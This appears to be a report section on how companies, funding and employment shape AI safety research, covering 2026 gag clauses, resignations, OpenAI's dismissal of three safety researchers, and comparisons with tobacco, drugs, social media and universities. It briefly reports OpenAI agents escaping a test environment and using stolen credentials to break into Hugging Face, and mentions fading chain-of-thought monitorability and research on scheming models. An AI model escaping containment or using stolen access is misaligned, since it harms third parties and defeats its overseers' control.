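A company can restrict what researchers say even after they leave. In 2024, OpenAI made departing staff sign an agreement not to criticise it. Kahn reports that they could lose shares they had already earned (vested equity) if they broke the agreement, refused to sign it or acknowledged that the clause existed. Altman said that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. He added that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and was rewriting its paperwork. The threat still deterred some of Kahn's sources, who would speak only anonymously because they feared losing their equity.

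Some Google DeepMind researchers in Britain have contracts that forbid them from ever criticising the company. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* describes their protest, which became public in the autumn of 2026. Google told staff on 30 October that it would not enforce the clause against people who leave. A few days later it said that new contracts no longer restrict criticism after employment ends, but it has not changed the existing ones. British law voids any clause that would prevent a protected disclosure, such as a report of a crime or a danger to health, but a researcher's opinion that a model's safety tests were poor may not qualify on its own. One employee told the Washington Post that even an unenforceable clause could intimidate people.

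Several safety researchers also resigned publicly in 2026. In February Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left with a letter saying "the world is in peril". Sharma also suggested that it was hard to make the organisation's principles truly guide its actions, according to 10News. The same week, an OpenAI researcher quit over plans for advertising in ChatGPT, which she feared could manipulate users. Alex Turner left Google DeepMind after failing to stop an agreement on military use of its models, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*. Two more DeepMind researchers, Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch, resigned over military work in October. David Robinson, a senior member of OpenAI's safety systems team, left in late September and criticised the company's "unimpeded optimism" in The Atlantic.

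Most of these people objected to a product, a contract or the company's general direction rather than to the suppression of a paper. Their departures are therefore far better evidence about how much influence safety staff have over a company than about whether reviewers censor research.

Researchers who leave one company often join another. Nolan cites an analysis by Zeki Data of research and advanced engineering staff who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months. It found that 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. These employers have the same kinds of power over their staff. Competition for talent gives researchers some protection, since a person with offers from three companies has less to fear from any one of them. But it does little to protect research that all three would rather avoid.

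### The October 2026 dismissals

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tomek Korbak became OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the break-in, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. Jasmine Wang co-led the programme that prepares safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. OpenAI dismissed all three around the start of October.

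OpenAI said on 1 October that the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted in Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). The Wall Street Journal's sources said the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They denied leaking to the press and said they had acted within their jobs and the company's norms. They wrote that Korbak had tried to follow the rules for dealing with METR, but OpenAI was still developing those rules during the investigation. Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI models monitorable. According to the letter, he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.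 The letter also said that Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting, and that the IT department had failed to remove it when she asked. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

Korbak wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave for firing him was how he had communicated with METR. The company gave no details and put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three researchers for putting safety above its near-term interests.

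*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement. In the statement, published in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said that the researchers broke "clear policies" and that the investigation found a serious breach of trust beyond anything in their letter, but it did not describe the breach. It said it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and forgives mistakes made in good faith. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors, which the researchers had feared it might abandon.

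The two sides disagree most directly about whether the policies were clear. If they were, OpenAI had an ordinary reason to act, since outside investigators depend on employees who can handle secrets. If OpenAI was still writing the policies, staff could have acted before the rules they were said to have broken existed. OpenAI presumably has the documents that would settle this.

Some of the evidence counts against simple retaliation. OpenAI had tolerated considerable open dissent. Korbak had written on Twitter that he was unhappy with much of what the company did, and glad he was allowed to say so. The letter notes that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for slower AI development. But Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, is sceptical because of an earlier case, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner says OpenAI used a pretext to fire him after he took security concerns to its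 board. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also dismissed a safety executive who opposed the release of erotic content on ChatGPT. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that the company accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false".

The dismissals could discourage other researchers whichever account is true. Staff who can't tell what their colleagues did wrong may avoid all contact with outside organisations, even conversations OpenAI would allow. The three researchers therefore asked the company to set out how employees may work with outsiders. Clear rules wouldn't limit OpenAI's power to dismiss people, but they would help researchers predict what could lead to dismissal.

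### The case for working inside

Even in a letter protesting their dismissal, Korbak and colleagues argued that safety staff inside OpenAI "see risks before anyone else". Employees can study a model before its release, while there is still time to change it. Korbak had been investigating why the company's newest models had become harder to monitor through their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. That question concerns how the company built the models, a process outsiders rarely see.

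Safety researchers also need computing power, which AI companies have in enormous quantities. Researchers at these companies may not get the share they expect, as happened with OpenAI's Superalignment team. But even a neglected team at a frontier company may be able to run experiments that most outside groups could not afford.

Insiders may also be able to change what the company does. Balesni discussed the monitoring commitments with board members and top executives. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face investigation, Altman publicly promised to host embedded evaluators. Korbak and Balesni had worked on that investigation, so their efforts may have contributed to the promise. Some attempts have failed, such as Turner's effort to prevent the military agreement. The public record probably understates insiders' influence, because resignations make the news but quietly persuading a manager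 to fix a model does not. How often safety staff delay or change a release is unknown.

A further argument is that companies do publish findings that embarrass them. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* lists several papers by Anthropic researchers on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. One found that models often prefer a well-written, agreeable answer to a correct one, probably because the people who rate answers during training do too. Another found that more training on such ratings can make some behaviour worse, such as by strengthening a model's political views. These papers reported problems with a method that the whole industry used in its products.

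OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has likewise said publicly that the ability to monitor a model's reasoning is fragile and getting worse. The company's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in is weaker evidence of candour, because the break-in had an outside victim and OpenAI could hardly have counted on keeping it secret. OpenAI deserves more credit for letting METR investigate and publish a detailed report, which went further than announcing the incident.

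Safety work helps to sell products. A chatbot that follows instructions and avoids insulting people is both safer and easier to sell, and Strauss and colleagues credit applied alignment research with helping to bring Anthropic's and OpenAI's products to prominence. Critics argue that a company's support for safety work therefore proves little.

But a method that makes money can still work, and where safety and profit coincide, the company has a reason to pay for research that might otherwise not happen. The objection is stronger where they diverge. Users may enjoy flattery, so a company might lose business by removing it. Anthropic published its sycophancy papers anyway, which is a point in favour of doing safety research inside a company. A critic could reply that candour is also good marketing for a company that presents itself as careful. That reply is hard to refute, but mainly because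 it would explain any finding a company published, whether or not it made the company look good.

A fairer test would be to examine what companies do with findings that would clearly reduce their sales. That would require records of the projects that managers refused and the papers that reviewers changed or held back. Companies don't publish those records, so outsiders have to rely on accounts like those of the former DeepMind researchers.

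Even if joining an AI company is the right choice for one researcher, it may not be right for all of them. Someone who joins gains early access to the company's models and perhaps some influence over them, and the field loses little if many others remain outside. But if most of the best researchers join, few will be left who can check the companies' work without the companies' permission.

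## How pressure in AI companies differs from other industries

Companies in many industries study the dangers of their own products, but they differ in how much they control the evidence. Tobacco companies could not stop outsiders from buying cigarettes and testing them. Drug companies cannot sell a new drug until a regulator has seen their trial results.

| Industry | Who can study the product | Testing before sale in the US | Pace of change | Public line on its dangers | Do safety findings improve the product? |
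|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmaceuticals | The maker, then anyone once it is on sale | Required | Slow | Admits side effects, stresses benefits | Seldom |
| Tobacco | Anyone who buys cigarettes | Not required in the decades of denial | Slow | Denied them | Seldom |
| Nuclear power | The operator and its regulator | Required | Slow | Argues that it controls them | They help to win a licence |
| Social media | Mostly the company | Not required | Constant | Disputes them or plays them down | Sometimes, at a cost in growth |
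| Frontier AI | Mostly the company | Not required by federal law | Every few months | Leaders warn of catastrophe | Often |

Social media is the closest match, and Meta, Google and Microsoft are in both businesses.

### Testing before release

Governments oversee many risky products before the public can buy them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) reviews the rules for products including drugs, new chemicals, pesticides and experimental aircraft, and describes how applicants must demonstrate safety with risk assessments and earlier test results. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that companies that build or run nuclear plants must submit a safety case.

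No US federal law requires anything similar for AI. An executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. It rules out compulsory licensing, but Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) suggests that the consequences of refusing could be serious enough to make the scheme nearly mandatory. In September six companies signed a White House accord that calls for outside auditors but creates no legal duties (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They have since agreed to hire those auditors by 31 December (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). Some states have their own audit laws. The MONITOR Act, one of three bills now before Congress, would require approval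 before release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes this as in effect formalising what the Trump administration already does.

The lack of a required trial both helps and hurts AI researchers. A drug that fails its trial may never reach the market, so its sponsor has a strong motive to tilt the result. An AI company can often release a model whatever its safety team finds, so less depends on any single test. But the company can also cancel the test or keep the result private. On balance, AI researchers are probably worse off, because a drug regulator waiting for a trial result will notice if it never arrives.

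### Data that only the company holds

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman et al.) argues that technology companies have an advantage that earlier industries lacked. Their products routinely record what users do, so the companies can discover harm without looking for it, and outsiders cannot see the records. Exxon made accurate forecasts of global warming in the late 1970s and did not disclose them, but climate scientists could take their own measurements and eventually reached the same conclusion. Researchers outside an AI company have no comparable way to observe millions of private conversations with a chatbot.

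Tobacco companies hid their internal research until lawsuits brought it out. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) puts the payments under the industry's legal settlement at $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years. The threat of such penalties can make a company more open or discourage it from gathering evidence at all. Four Meta employees gave Congress documents to support their claim that the company had suppressed research on children's safety in virtual reality. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, the employees said Meta's lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data, such as data on children using the headsets. Meta said any deletions were meant to protect minors' privacy.

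AI is more open than social media in one respect, because anyone can put test questions to a chatbot that is on sale, whereas only Facebook can change how Facebook ranks posts. Researchers can also download Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen, which The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* describes as not far behind the leaders. Both kinds of access weaken the companies' control over research on how AI models behave in general. They do little to help researchers learn how a particular company trained a model, what the model did inside the company or how it has affected its users.

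### Meta's 2020 election study

In the spring of 2020, Meta, then called Facebook, agreed to let academics study its effects on that year's US election. Two professors, Joshua Tucker and Talia Stroud, led the outside team, which took no money from the company. "It was crucial to our independence," Tucker told the journalist Kurt Wagner (2020).

Meta paid for the study, but the academics had the final say over the design, the interpretation and the wording of the papers. They also appointed their own press team and kept Meta's publicists out of their discussions. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, served as the project's rapporteur, an independent observer who would report on how well the arrangement worked. He attended more than 500 hours of meetings and conducted 41 interviews.

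His verdict appeared in Science in 2023 under the title "Independence by Permission". He judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but did not think the project should be a model for others. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he described several limits on the academics:

- Meta could refuse a request on privacy or legal grounds. It also refused to let the academics invent new features that might reduce polarisation, so they could test only changes such as showing posts in date order.
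- The academics never held the raw data on individual users. They could check code and watch on a shared screen while Meta's researchers ran it.
- They chose from what they knew existed. One team asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta said no. After Science had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that they could have used network data after all, and that another paper in the project was using some.
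- Meta's researchers recommended finishing the experiments first, and told the rapporteur they expected those to show the smallest effects. Experiments were also the quickest to analyse, so the advice had an innocent explanation.

Wagner could not tell whether the dispute over network data came from evasion or a misunderstanding. Former employees told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. However, Columbia Journalism Review reports that, according to Wagner and several of the researchers, Meta provided virtually all the data they asked for and did not try to influence the research.

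The first four papers came out in July 2023. In the experiments, changing what people saw in their feeds for about three months did not reduce political polarisation. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) said the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence". Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global affairs, presented the results as further evidence that the platforms' key features do not by themselves cause harmful polarisation. Science objected to this interpretation, and Wagner agreed with the journal. He said that almost nobody had claimed social media was the only cause, and that polarisation was unlikely to fall during a heated election campaign. The academics did have some power over the announcement. Meta had wanted to publish Clegg's statement before the papers, but it held back when Tucker and Stroud protested.

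A more serious dispute followed a year later over one of the papers, in which Andrew Guess and colleagues compared Facebook's normal feed with one that showed the newest posts first. Untrustworthy content made up a 40.9 percent smaller share of the normal feed, which suggested that Facebook's algorithm protected users against misinformation. But the paper did not report 63 emergency changes that Meta made to its feed during the experiment to suppress false claims about the election. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) used separate Facebook data and found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 percent around that time.

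A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the newest-first feed had 100 units of untrustworthy content and the normal feed had 59. If the emergency changes had cut the normal feed's figure by 24 percent throughout the experiment, it would have been about 78 without them, and the algorithm's apparent advantage would shrink from 41 percent to 22 percent. The true correction could be larger or smaller, because the two studies measured untrustworthy content differently and their dates do not match exactly. Guess and colleagues had also acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results.

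Meta made the changes in response to a tense election, and nobody has shown that it meant to skew the study's results. The New York Times and a congressional committee had described some of the changes. Still, the academics had registered their plans in advance, while Meta did not have to register its own, so it could change what they were studying while they measured it. Bagchi and colleagues could correct the record only because Meta had earlier released the data they used. Meta has not updated that dataset since 2022.

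The academics in this project had refused Meta's money, kept control of the text and worked with an independent observer present, but they still depended on Meta to tell them what was happening on its platform. An outside AI evaluator who takes no payment from AI companies depends on them for information in much the same way.

### Faster products and slower science

Meta's partners had planned to publish in the summer of 2021 but finished their first papers two years late. In AI, that delay would have outlasted several generations of models. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier is like three years in the rest of the world. Even the quickest academic conferences take about three months to publish a paper. An AI company therefore gains more from a delay than a drug company does. If it holds a critical report for six months,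 customers may have moved to the next model before anyone reads it.

AI companies also have less to fear from bad news about their products than drug companies do, because they can change those products quickly. A drug's chemistry is fixed, so a dangerous side effect can end a product that took a decade to develop. An AI company can often retrain its model, or announce that the next one behaves better. This should make it more willing to admit flaws it knows how to fix.

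Safety work helps AI companies sell their models, whereas a tobacco company had no comparable use for proof that smoking causes cancer. This is the clearest way in which AI safety researchers face less pressure than researchers in other industries, at least if their findings lead to a better model. Other safety researchers may face more pressure, because their projects compete for staff and computing power with safety work that earns money.

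Companies can also choose which fixes to publicise. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite a paper by Facebook employees that reported less hate speech after the company banned several important accounts, but they know of no published Facebook research on attempts that failed. The bans may not have caused the drop, because Facebook imposed them during a surge in hate speech that later subsided on every platform. Tobacco companies similarly promoted cigarette filters, which were at best a partial remedy.

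### When the company itself warns of disaster

Unlike tobacco executives, who denied that their product was deadly, the heads of AI companies say that theirs might be. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. On 12 September 2026, he published an essay urging the industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct.

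Many people doubt the motives of AI companies that warn about the dangers of AI. Transformer describes the warnings as "safety-washing", in which a company says that AI could be catastrophic and then presents itself as the responsible builder who must get there first. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) sets out a similarly cynical reading, in which regulators who believe that only the companies understand the danger may let them guide their own oversight. Rules can also hurt competitors. In June 2026, OpenAI called for compulsory government tests of the most powerful models, which The Decoder notes would favour large, well-funded companies and might shut Chinese rivals out of the American market. In a post quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), President Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that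 would bankrupt them, and called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax".

A company can profit from a true warning, so none of this shows that the danger is imaginary. What the leaders are willing to give up is a better guide to their sincerity. Amodei called for a slowdown while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, when investors might not welcome slower development. But he wanted the whole industry to slow down, and a company loses much less if its rivals slow down too. The step Anthropic took alone was its promise to host embedded evaluators. Later that month the companies signed the White House accord. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a hostile commentary, points out that the accord's terms are weaker than what any of them had demanded in public, and that the signatories already had most of the controls it lists.

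AI companies' public warnings about the technology change which findings are unwelcome inside the companies. A tobacco company scientist who showed that smoking kills contradicted the company's public position. An AI researcher who shows that future models could deceive people supports what the chief executive has been saying, and the company may even publicize the finding. A finding that the company's own safeguards do not work is less welcome, because the company's claim to be more careful than its competitors depends on them. General warnings can also meet resistance. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a "much, much lower bar" for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides.

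### Researchers who share the concern

Many AI safety researchers chose the field because they were worried about AI, and some have given up jobs over that worry. Jacob Coxon left OpenAI for Anthropic because he thought it was more cautious. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reports that he quit the industry in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". By then, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to help slow the automation of AI development. Employees with such convictions are harder to silence, so shared concern protects candour to some extent.

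Concern about AI's dangers can also give researchers an excuse for silence. Someone who believes that a careful company must stay ahead of reckless ones may decide that publishing its failures would only help the reckless. Private concern doesn't protect the public by itself, either. Most of the scientists who took the tobacco council's money thought that smoking was deadly, and the companies benefited from their work anyway. Concern can also bias research towards finding danger. A paper on AI "scheming", in which models might secretly work against their users, warns that worried researchers may read too much into signs of rogue behaviour, according to a quotation in Transformer.

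OpenAI and Anthropic have both filed confidentially to go public, so a researcher who owns shares in either company could lose savings by writing a damaging report about it. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that lead auditors own no shares directly in the company they audit, and that everyone else on the audit disclose theirs. Company employees rarely face such a rule. Owning shares adds to the pressure even on people who would never knowingly change a result, because they may still find reasons to check an unwelcome result more strictly than a welcome one.

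The small number of employers adds to the pressure. A medical researcher who offends one drug company can work for another, or for one of thousands of hospitals and universities. An AI safety specialist has a handful of frontier companies to choose from, plus some nonprofits whose staff, as Transformer describes, often have colleagues, friends and partners at those companies. These close ties help people share warnings quickly, but they also make it more awkward to criticise a company in public.

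A few companies have ties to much of the research on social media. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in leading journals. It found that 49 percent had an author who had worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft recently enough that the journal's rules called for disclosure. Fewer than half of those papers disclosed the ties. Only 21 percent of the authors had ties, but those with six or more papers in these journals almost always did. About a third of the academic editors also had ties. Allowing for anonymous reviewers, the study estimates that only one paper in five had no industry ties among its authors, editors or reviewers.

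An industry tie does not show that a paper is wrong, and the best researchers may attract the most offers. The choice of subjects is more suggestive of industry influence, since ties were unusually common in research on why people share false news and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. AI safety has fewer specialists than social media research and depends even more on the companies' models, so a similar concentration of ties would not be surprising.

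### What medicine has already solved

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* argues that technology research needs the safeguards used in medicine, plus some that medicine has not needed. Medical researchers register clinical trials publicly, so outsiders can see that a trial took place even if nobody publishes the result. Technology journals seldom require registration. They also often waive ethics board approval for company experiments, although university researchers would need it. This lets companies publish experiments on millions of users that no outsider could ethically repeat.

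Registering studies would be less effective in technology than in medicine, because a company can try out a study privately and register only the version that gives the answer it likes. Bak-Coleman and colleagues therefore also want laws that give researchers access to company data, secure facilities where independent boards decide who may use the data, and publication of internal research after a set period. They also ask for more public money. Meta spent $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024, while US federal grants for research on misinformation came to $267 million over four years. An average year of those grants equals about 0.15 percent of Meta's research and development budget, though most of that budget goes to building products.

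Drug trials still favour their sponsors after decades of registries and disclosure rules, which suggests that similar rules would only modestly reduce bias in AI safety research. The rules have made missing results easier to notice, and AI companies could achieve the same by listing every safety test they begin, including those that managers stop. AI safety findings are also harder to check than medical ones. Cardiologists could check heart drugs by counting deaths, but researchers who study AI catastrophes cannot count events that have not happened, so they rely on substitutes such as a model's behaviour in a simulated test.

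Compulsory publication could also backfire, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues concede, because companies might respond by doing less research. As a fallback, they propose making companies disclose which experiments they have run, even if the results stay private. A company could still avoid embarrassing results by not running the experiment. Drug regulators prevent this by refusing to license untested drugs, but no US agency yet has that power over AI models.

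## What universities and government institutes protect

Universities and government institutes do not sell AI models, so their researchers can report that a model is dangerous without reducing their employer's sales. The two kinds of institution protect researchers in very different ways. A tenured professor can publish almost anything but seldom sees a model before its release. Government testers may get the model early, but they work for a minister, who can have reasons to keep the results quiet or to emphasize them.

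### Tenure

Academic freedom is a scholar's right to choose what to study, how to study it and what to say about the results. Tenure protects that right by giving the scholar a permanent job, which a university can end only for a serious reason such as misconduct. Professors also don't normally need a manager's permission to submit a paper. When Google told Timnit Gebru to withdraw her paper on large language models in 2020, it used a power that university presidents don't ordinarily have.

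Tenure doesn't come with computers, data or assistants, so a professor can be free to study a question but lack the resources to do so. It also doesn't protect a laboratory's junior members. A doctoral student who hopes to join an AI company next year has a reason to avoid offending it, even if the professor in charge doesn't.

### Why a university can promise freedom

Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008) argue in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* that society needs universities for research, rather than just subsidised firms, because only universities can promise scientists control over their work. Scientists value that control enough to accept lower pay. Firms have to pay them more, but can direct them to whatever is most profitable.

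Their model follows a line of research through several stages towards a product. Each stage works as follows:

1. A scientist can take a practical approach, which may carry the project to the next stage, or an alternative, which can't.
2. The practical approach succeeds with probability *p*, and completing the stage is worth *W*.
3. With probability *α*, the scientist would choose the practical approach anyway.
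4. A scientist who is free to choose will work for a basic wage, *R*. One who has to take the less appealing approach wants an extra *z*.

A university pays *R* and lets the scientist choose, so it gets practical research only some of the time. A firm always insists on the practical approach. It has to add (1 − *α*)*z* to the wage, to cover the chance that the scientist will dislike the work. The expected returns are:

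University: *αpW* − *R*

Firm: *pW* − *R* − (1 − *α*)*z*

The firm does better if *pW* is greater than *z*. The scientist's tastes, *α*, don't affect this comparison, because they change both the firm's gain from giving orders and the amount it pays for that right by the same proportion.

Invented numbers can illustrate the switch. Suppose the practical approach has a 10% chance of success, the scientist has a 50% chance of choosing it unprompted, and *z* is $100,000. The firm then pays the scientist $50,000 more than the university does.

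| Value of completing the stage | University's expected return, before the basic wage | Firm's expected return, before the basic wage |
|---|---|---|
| $600,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| $1 million | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| $2 million | $100,000 | $150,000 |

Completing a stage is worth more as a project nears the market, because fewer stages remain at which it could fail. A line of research should therefore start in universities and move to firms at the first stage where *pW* exceeds *z*. Moving it back later is never worthwhile.

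Moving research from universities to firms too early can reduce its chance of reaching the market. Aghion and colleagues model an eight-stage project in which employers hire as many scientists as they find worthwhile. The best plan keeps the first three stages in universities and gives the project a 7.8 percent chance of reaching the market. If a firm takes over after the first stage, the chance falls to 4.4 percent, because higher wages lead the firm to hire too few scientists for the early work. The example somewhat favors universities because it sets academic wages at zero.

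The alternative approach may also be useful, since a scientist who steps back from the immediate task sometimes opens up a new field. If so, universities have a further advantage, and the research should stay there longer. Aghion and colleagues cite a study of 49 venture-backed firms, only one of which changed its main line of business during the study period. They call this evidence suggestive, and it concerns business plans more than science.

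Firms can offer some freedom. Both 3M and Google have let certain employees spend a day a week on their own projects. But managers keep the right to overrule them, and in the model they use that right more as a project gets closer to making money. That fits the former Google DeepMind engineer's complaint about researchers having to switch to working on products. University administrators don't share in the profits from a discovery, so they have little reason to supervise scientists so closely.

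Aghion and colleagues were mainly interested in how to produce more innovation. Their model doesn't include unwelcome findings, but it can be extended to cover them. A firm values a completed study by how much it adds to profits. A study that exposes an unsafe product may greatly benefit the public but reduce the firm's profits, unless the firm can fix the fault and sell a better version. Under the model, a firm would never choose to do research like this, so that research has to stay in universities or other public bodies.

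In the model, universities have an advantage because salaries are the only cost and scientists accept lower pay in exchange for freedom. That advantage does not extend to computing power, because freedom does not lower the price of computer chips.

### What scientists give up to publish

In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), Scott Stern tested whether scientists accept lower pay for more freedom. He studied new biology PhDs who had several job offers and compared the offers each person received. Comparing salaries between people could be misleading, because the best scientists may receive both more freedom and more money. Jobs that let scientists pursue their own research or encouraged them to publish it paid substantially less. Aghion and colleagues put the difference at roughly 20 to 30 percent of salary.

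The estimate may understate how much scientists value freedom, because it covers only people willing to consider both kinds of job and so excludes those who would refuse to work for a firm at any salary.

*The Price of Silence* later surveyed 1,400 junior life scientists about industry jobs that allowed or restricted publishing, and found that the extra pay they wanted to give up publishing varied widely. Some would have given it up for no extra pay. Scientists who saw publishing mainly as a way to advance knowledge wanted more than those who saw it as a way to get a better job, and more able scientists also wanted more.

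A company that restricts publishing can therefore recruit people who don't much mind the restriction for less money than people who do. Its researchers may seem content with the review process partly because those who would have objected went elsewhere. These estimates come from biology, and the figures for AI could differ considerably. An AI researcher who leaves a university may gain computing power as well as a higher salary, so joining a company can look better for their research too.

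### Falling behind the companies

MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* introduces a 2023 article in *Science* in which Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured how far universities had fallen behind companies. In 2021, companies' image-recognition models were on average 29 times as big as universities'. Companies built 11 percent of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96 percent in 2021. On 20 standard tests of AI performance, companies held the record, alone or with a university, 62 percent of the time before 2017 and 91 percent from 2020 on.

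Public money did not keep up. Demand for the chips used in AI grew 25-fold from 2013 on Canada's national computing platform for academics, which could recently meet only a fifth of that demand. Companies around the world spent more than $340 billion on AI in 2021, over 100 times as much as the US government's civilian agencies and the European Commission combined. Much of the companies' money went to products, so the gap in research spending was smaller. By comparison, companies have recently paid for only about half of drug research.

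Universities also lost staff to companies, which by the late 2010s were hiring AI professors away from North American universities at eight times the 2006 rate. Tenure protects professors from dismissal but can't stop companies from making them better offers.

These figures end before ChatGPT's release, but companies have kept their lead in building models. Small university models are poorly suited to some safety research, because certain behaviours seem to emerge only in very large models. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson wanted universities to have enough capacity to audit companies' models or build alternatives in the public interest, but did not argue that universities should do any particular share of AI research.

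Some audits need very little computing power. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini, an academic, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, documented racial and gender bias in commercial face-recognition systems by testing products already on sale. Academics can seldom test a company's best model before its release, when a warning would be most useful.

Time is also short. Academics can post a paper online as soon as they finish it, so slow journals and conferences mainly delay the expert review that would make officials trust its warnings. *Studying People to Study AI*, a survey of 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, 71 percent of them in academia, found that the main obstacle to research on people was a lack of time, money and participants. Many respondents also described tensions with their mentors or institutions. The survey did not cover obstacles to purely technical work.

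### Company money in universities

Tenured professors may still rely on companies for grants. Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compare technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's. They argue that funding can improve a company's image, influence a university's decisions and the questions its scientists study, and help the company find sympathetic academics.

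A case from the tobacco industry shows how a company can put pressure on a university without threatening anyone's job. Law students at the University of Toronto helped bring criminal charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor. Imperial Tobacco, which had regularly supported the law faculty's annual conference, then withheld its money. The students kept their academic freedom, but the faculty learned that it could lose funding over what its students did.

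Abdalla and Abdalla examined who funds and organises AI conferences. Every year since 2015, the top sponsors of NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conference, had included at least two large technology companies, and in some recent years more than five. From 2015 to 2019, all but one of its workshops on ethics or fairness had an organiser who worked, or had recently worked, for such a company. Even FAccT, a conference about the social effects of technology, had accepted funding from technology companies in each of its first three years.

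Sponsorship does not show that a company changed anyone's research. Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that they can't prove intent, since lawsuits revealed the tobacco companies' motives and nobody has comparable documents from the technology companies. They also chose the tobacco comparison partly for the disgust it provokes, so it gets readers' attention but is a poor measure of the problem. Still, Google itself has treated funding as a reason to doubt research. It questioned critical work by the Campaign for Accountability, a watchdog group, because Google's rival Oracle had paid for it.

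In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch, Ruas and two colleagues (2025) cite earlier work that found that 59 percent of papers about AI's ethical and social effects in leading journals had authors with financial ties to large technology companies. For their own study, they collected about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences and identified the funders named in the acknowledgements. Companies funded 0.6 percent of the papers in 1998, 4 percent in 2016, 11 percent in 2020 and 9 percent in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, companies funded about 10 percent of the papers, public or nonprofit bodies funded 51 percent, and the rest named no funder.

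| Funder named in the paper | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 |
| Public or nonprofit body only | 25,190 | 44 | 171 |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 |

Gnewuch and Ruas report that the median company-funded paper received about twice as many citations as the median paper with only public or nonprofit funding. They also report that 12 percent of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 percent of the others, but this comparison is misleading because company-funded papers needed at least 570 citations to qualify and the others needed at least 893. The correlation between funding and citations was only 0.133, so funding accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation. Companies may also choose to fund researchers whose work would have been popular anyway.

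The evidence that company funding makes research insular is weak. Company-funded papers cited one another somewhat more than other papers cited them, which is the "greater insularity" in the paper's title. But papers with other funding, and papers with none, were even more biased toward citing their own groups.

A direct share of 10 percent suggests that most academic AI research does not depend on company grants. The share with some form of company support is probably higher, because acknowledgements often omit free computing power, datasets and access to models. The study covers AI research in general, and safety research could be more or less dependent. Popular company-funded work can also influence people who received no company money, as happened with the heart drugs.

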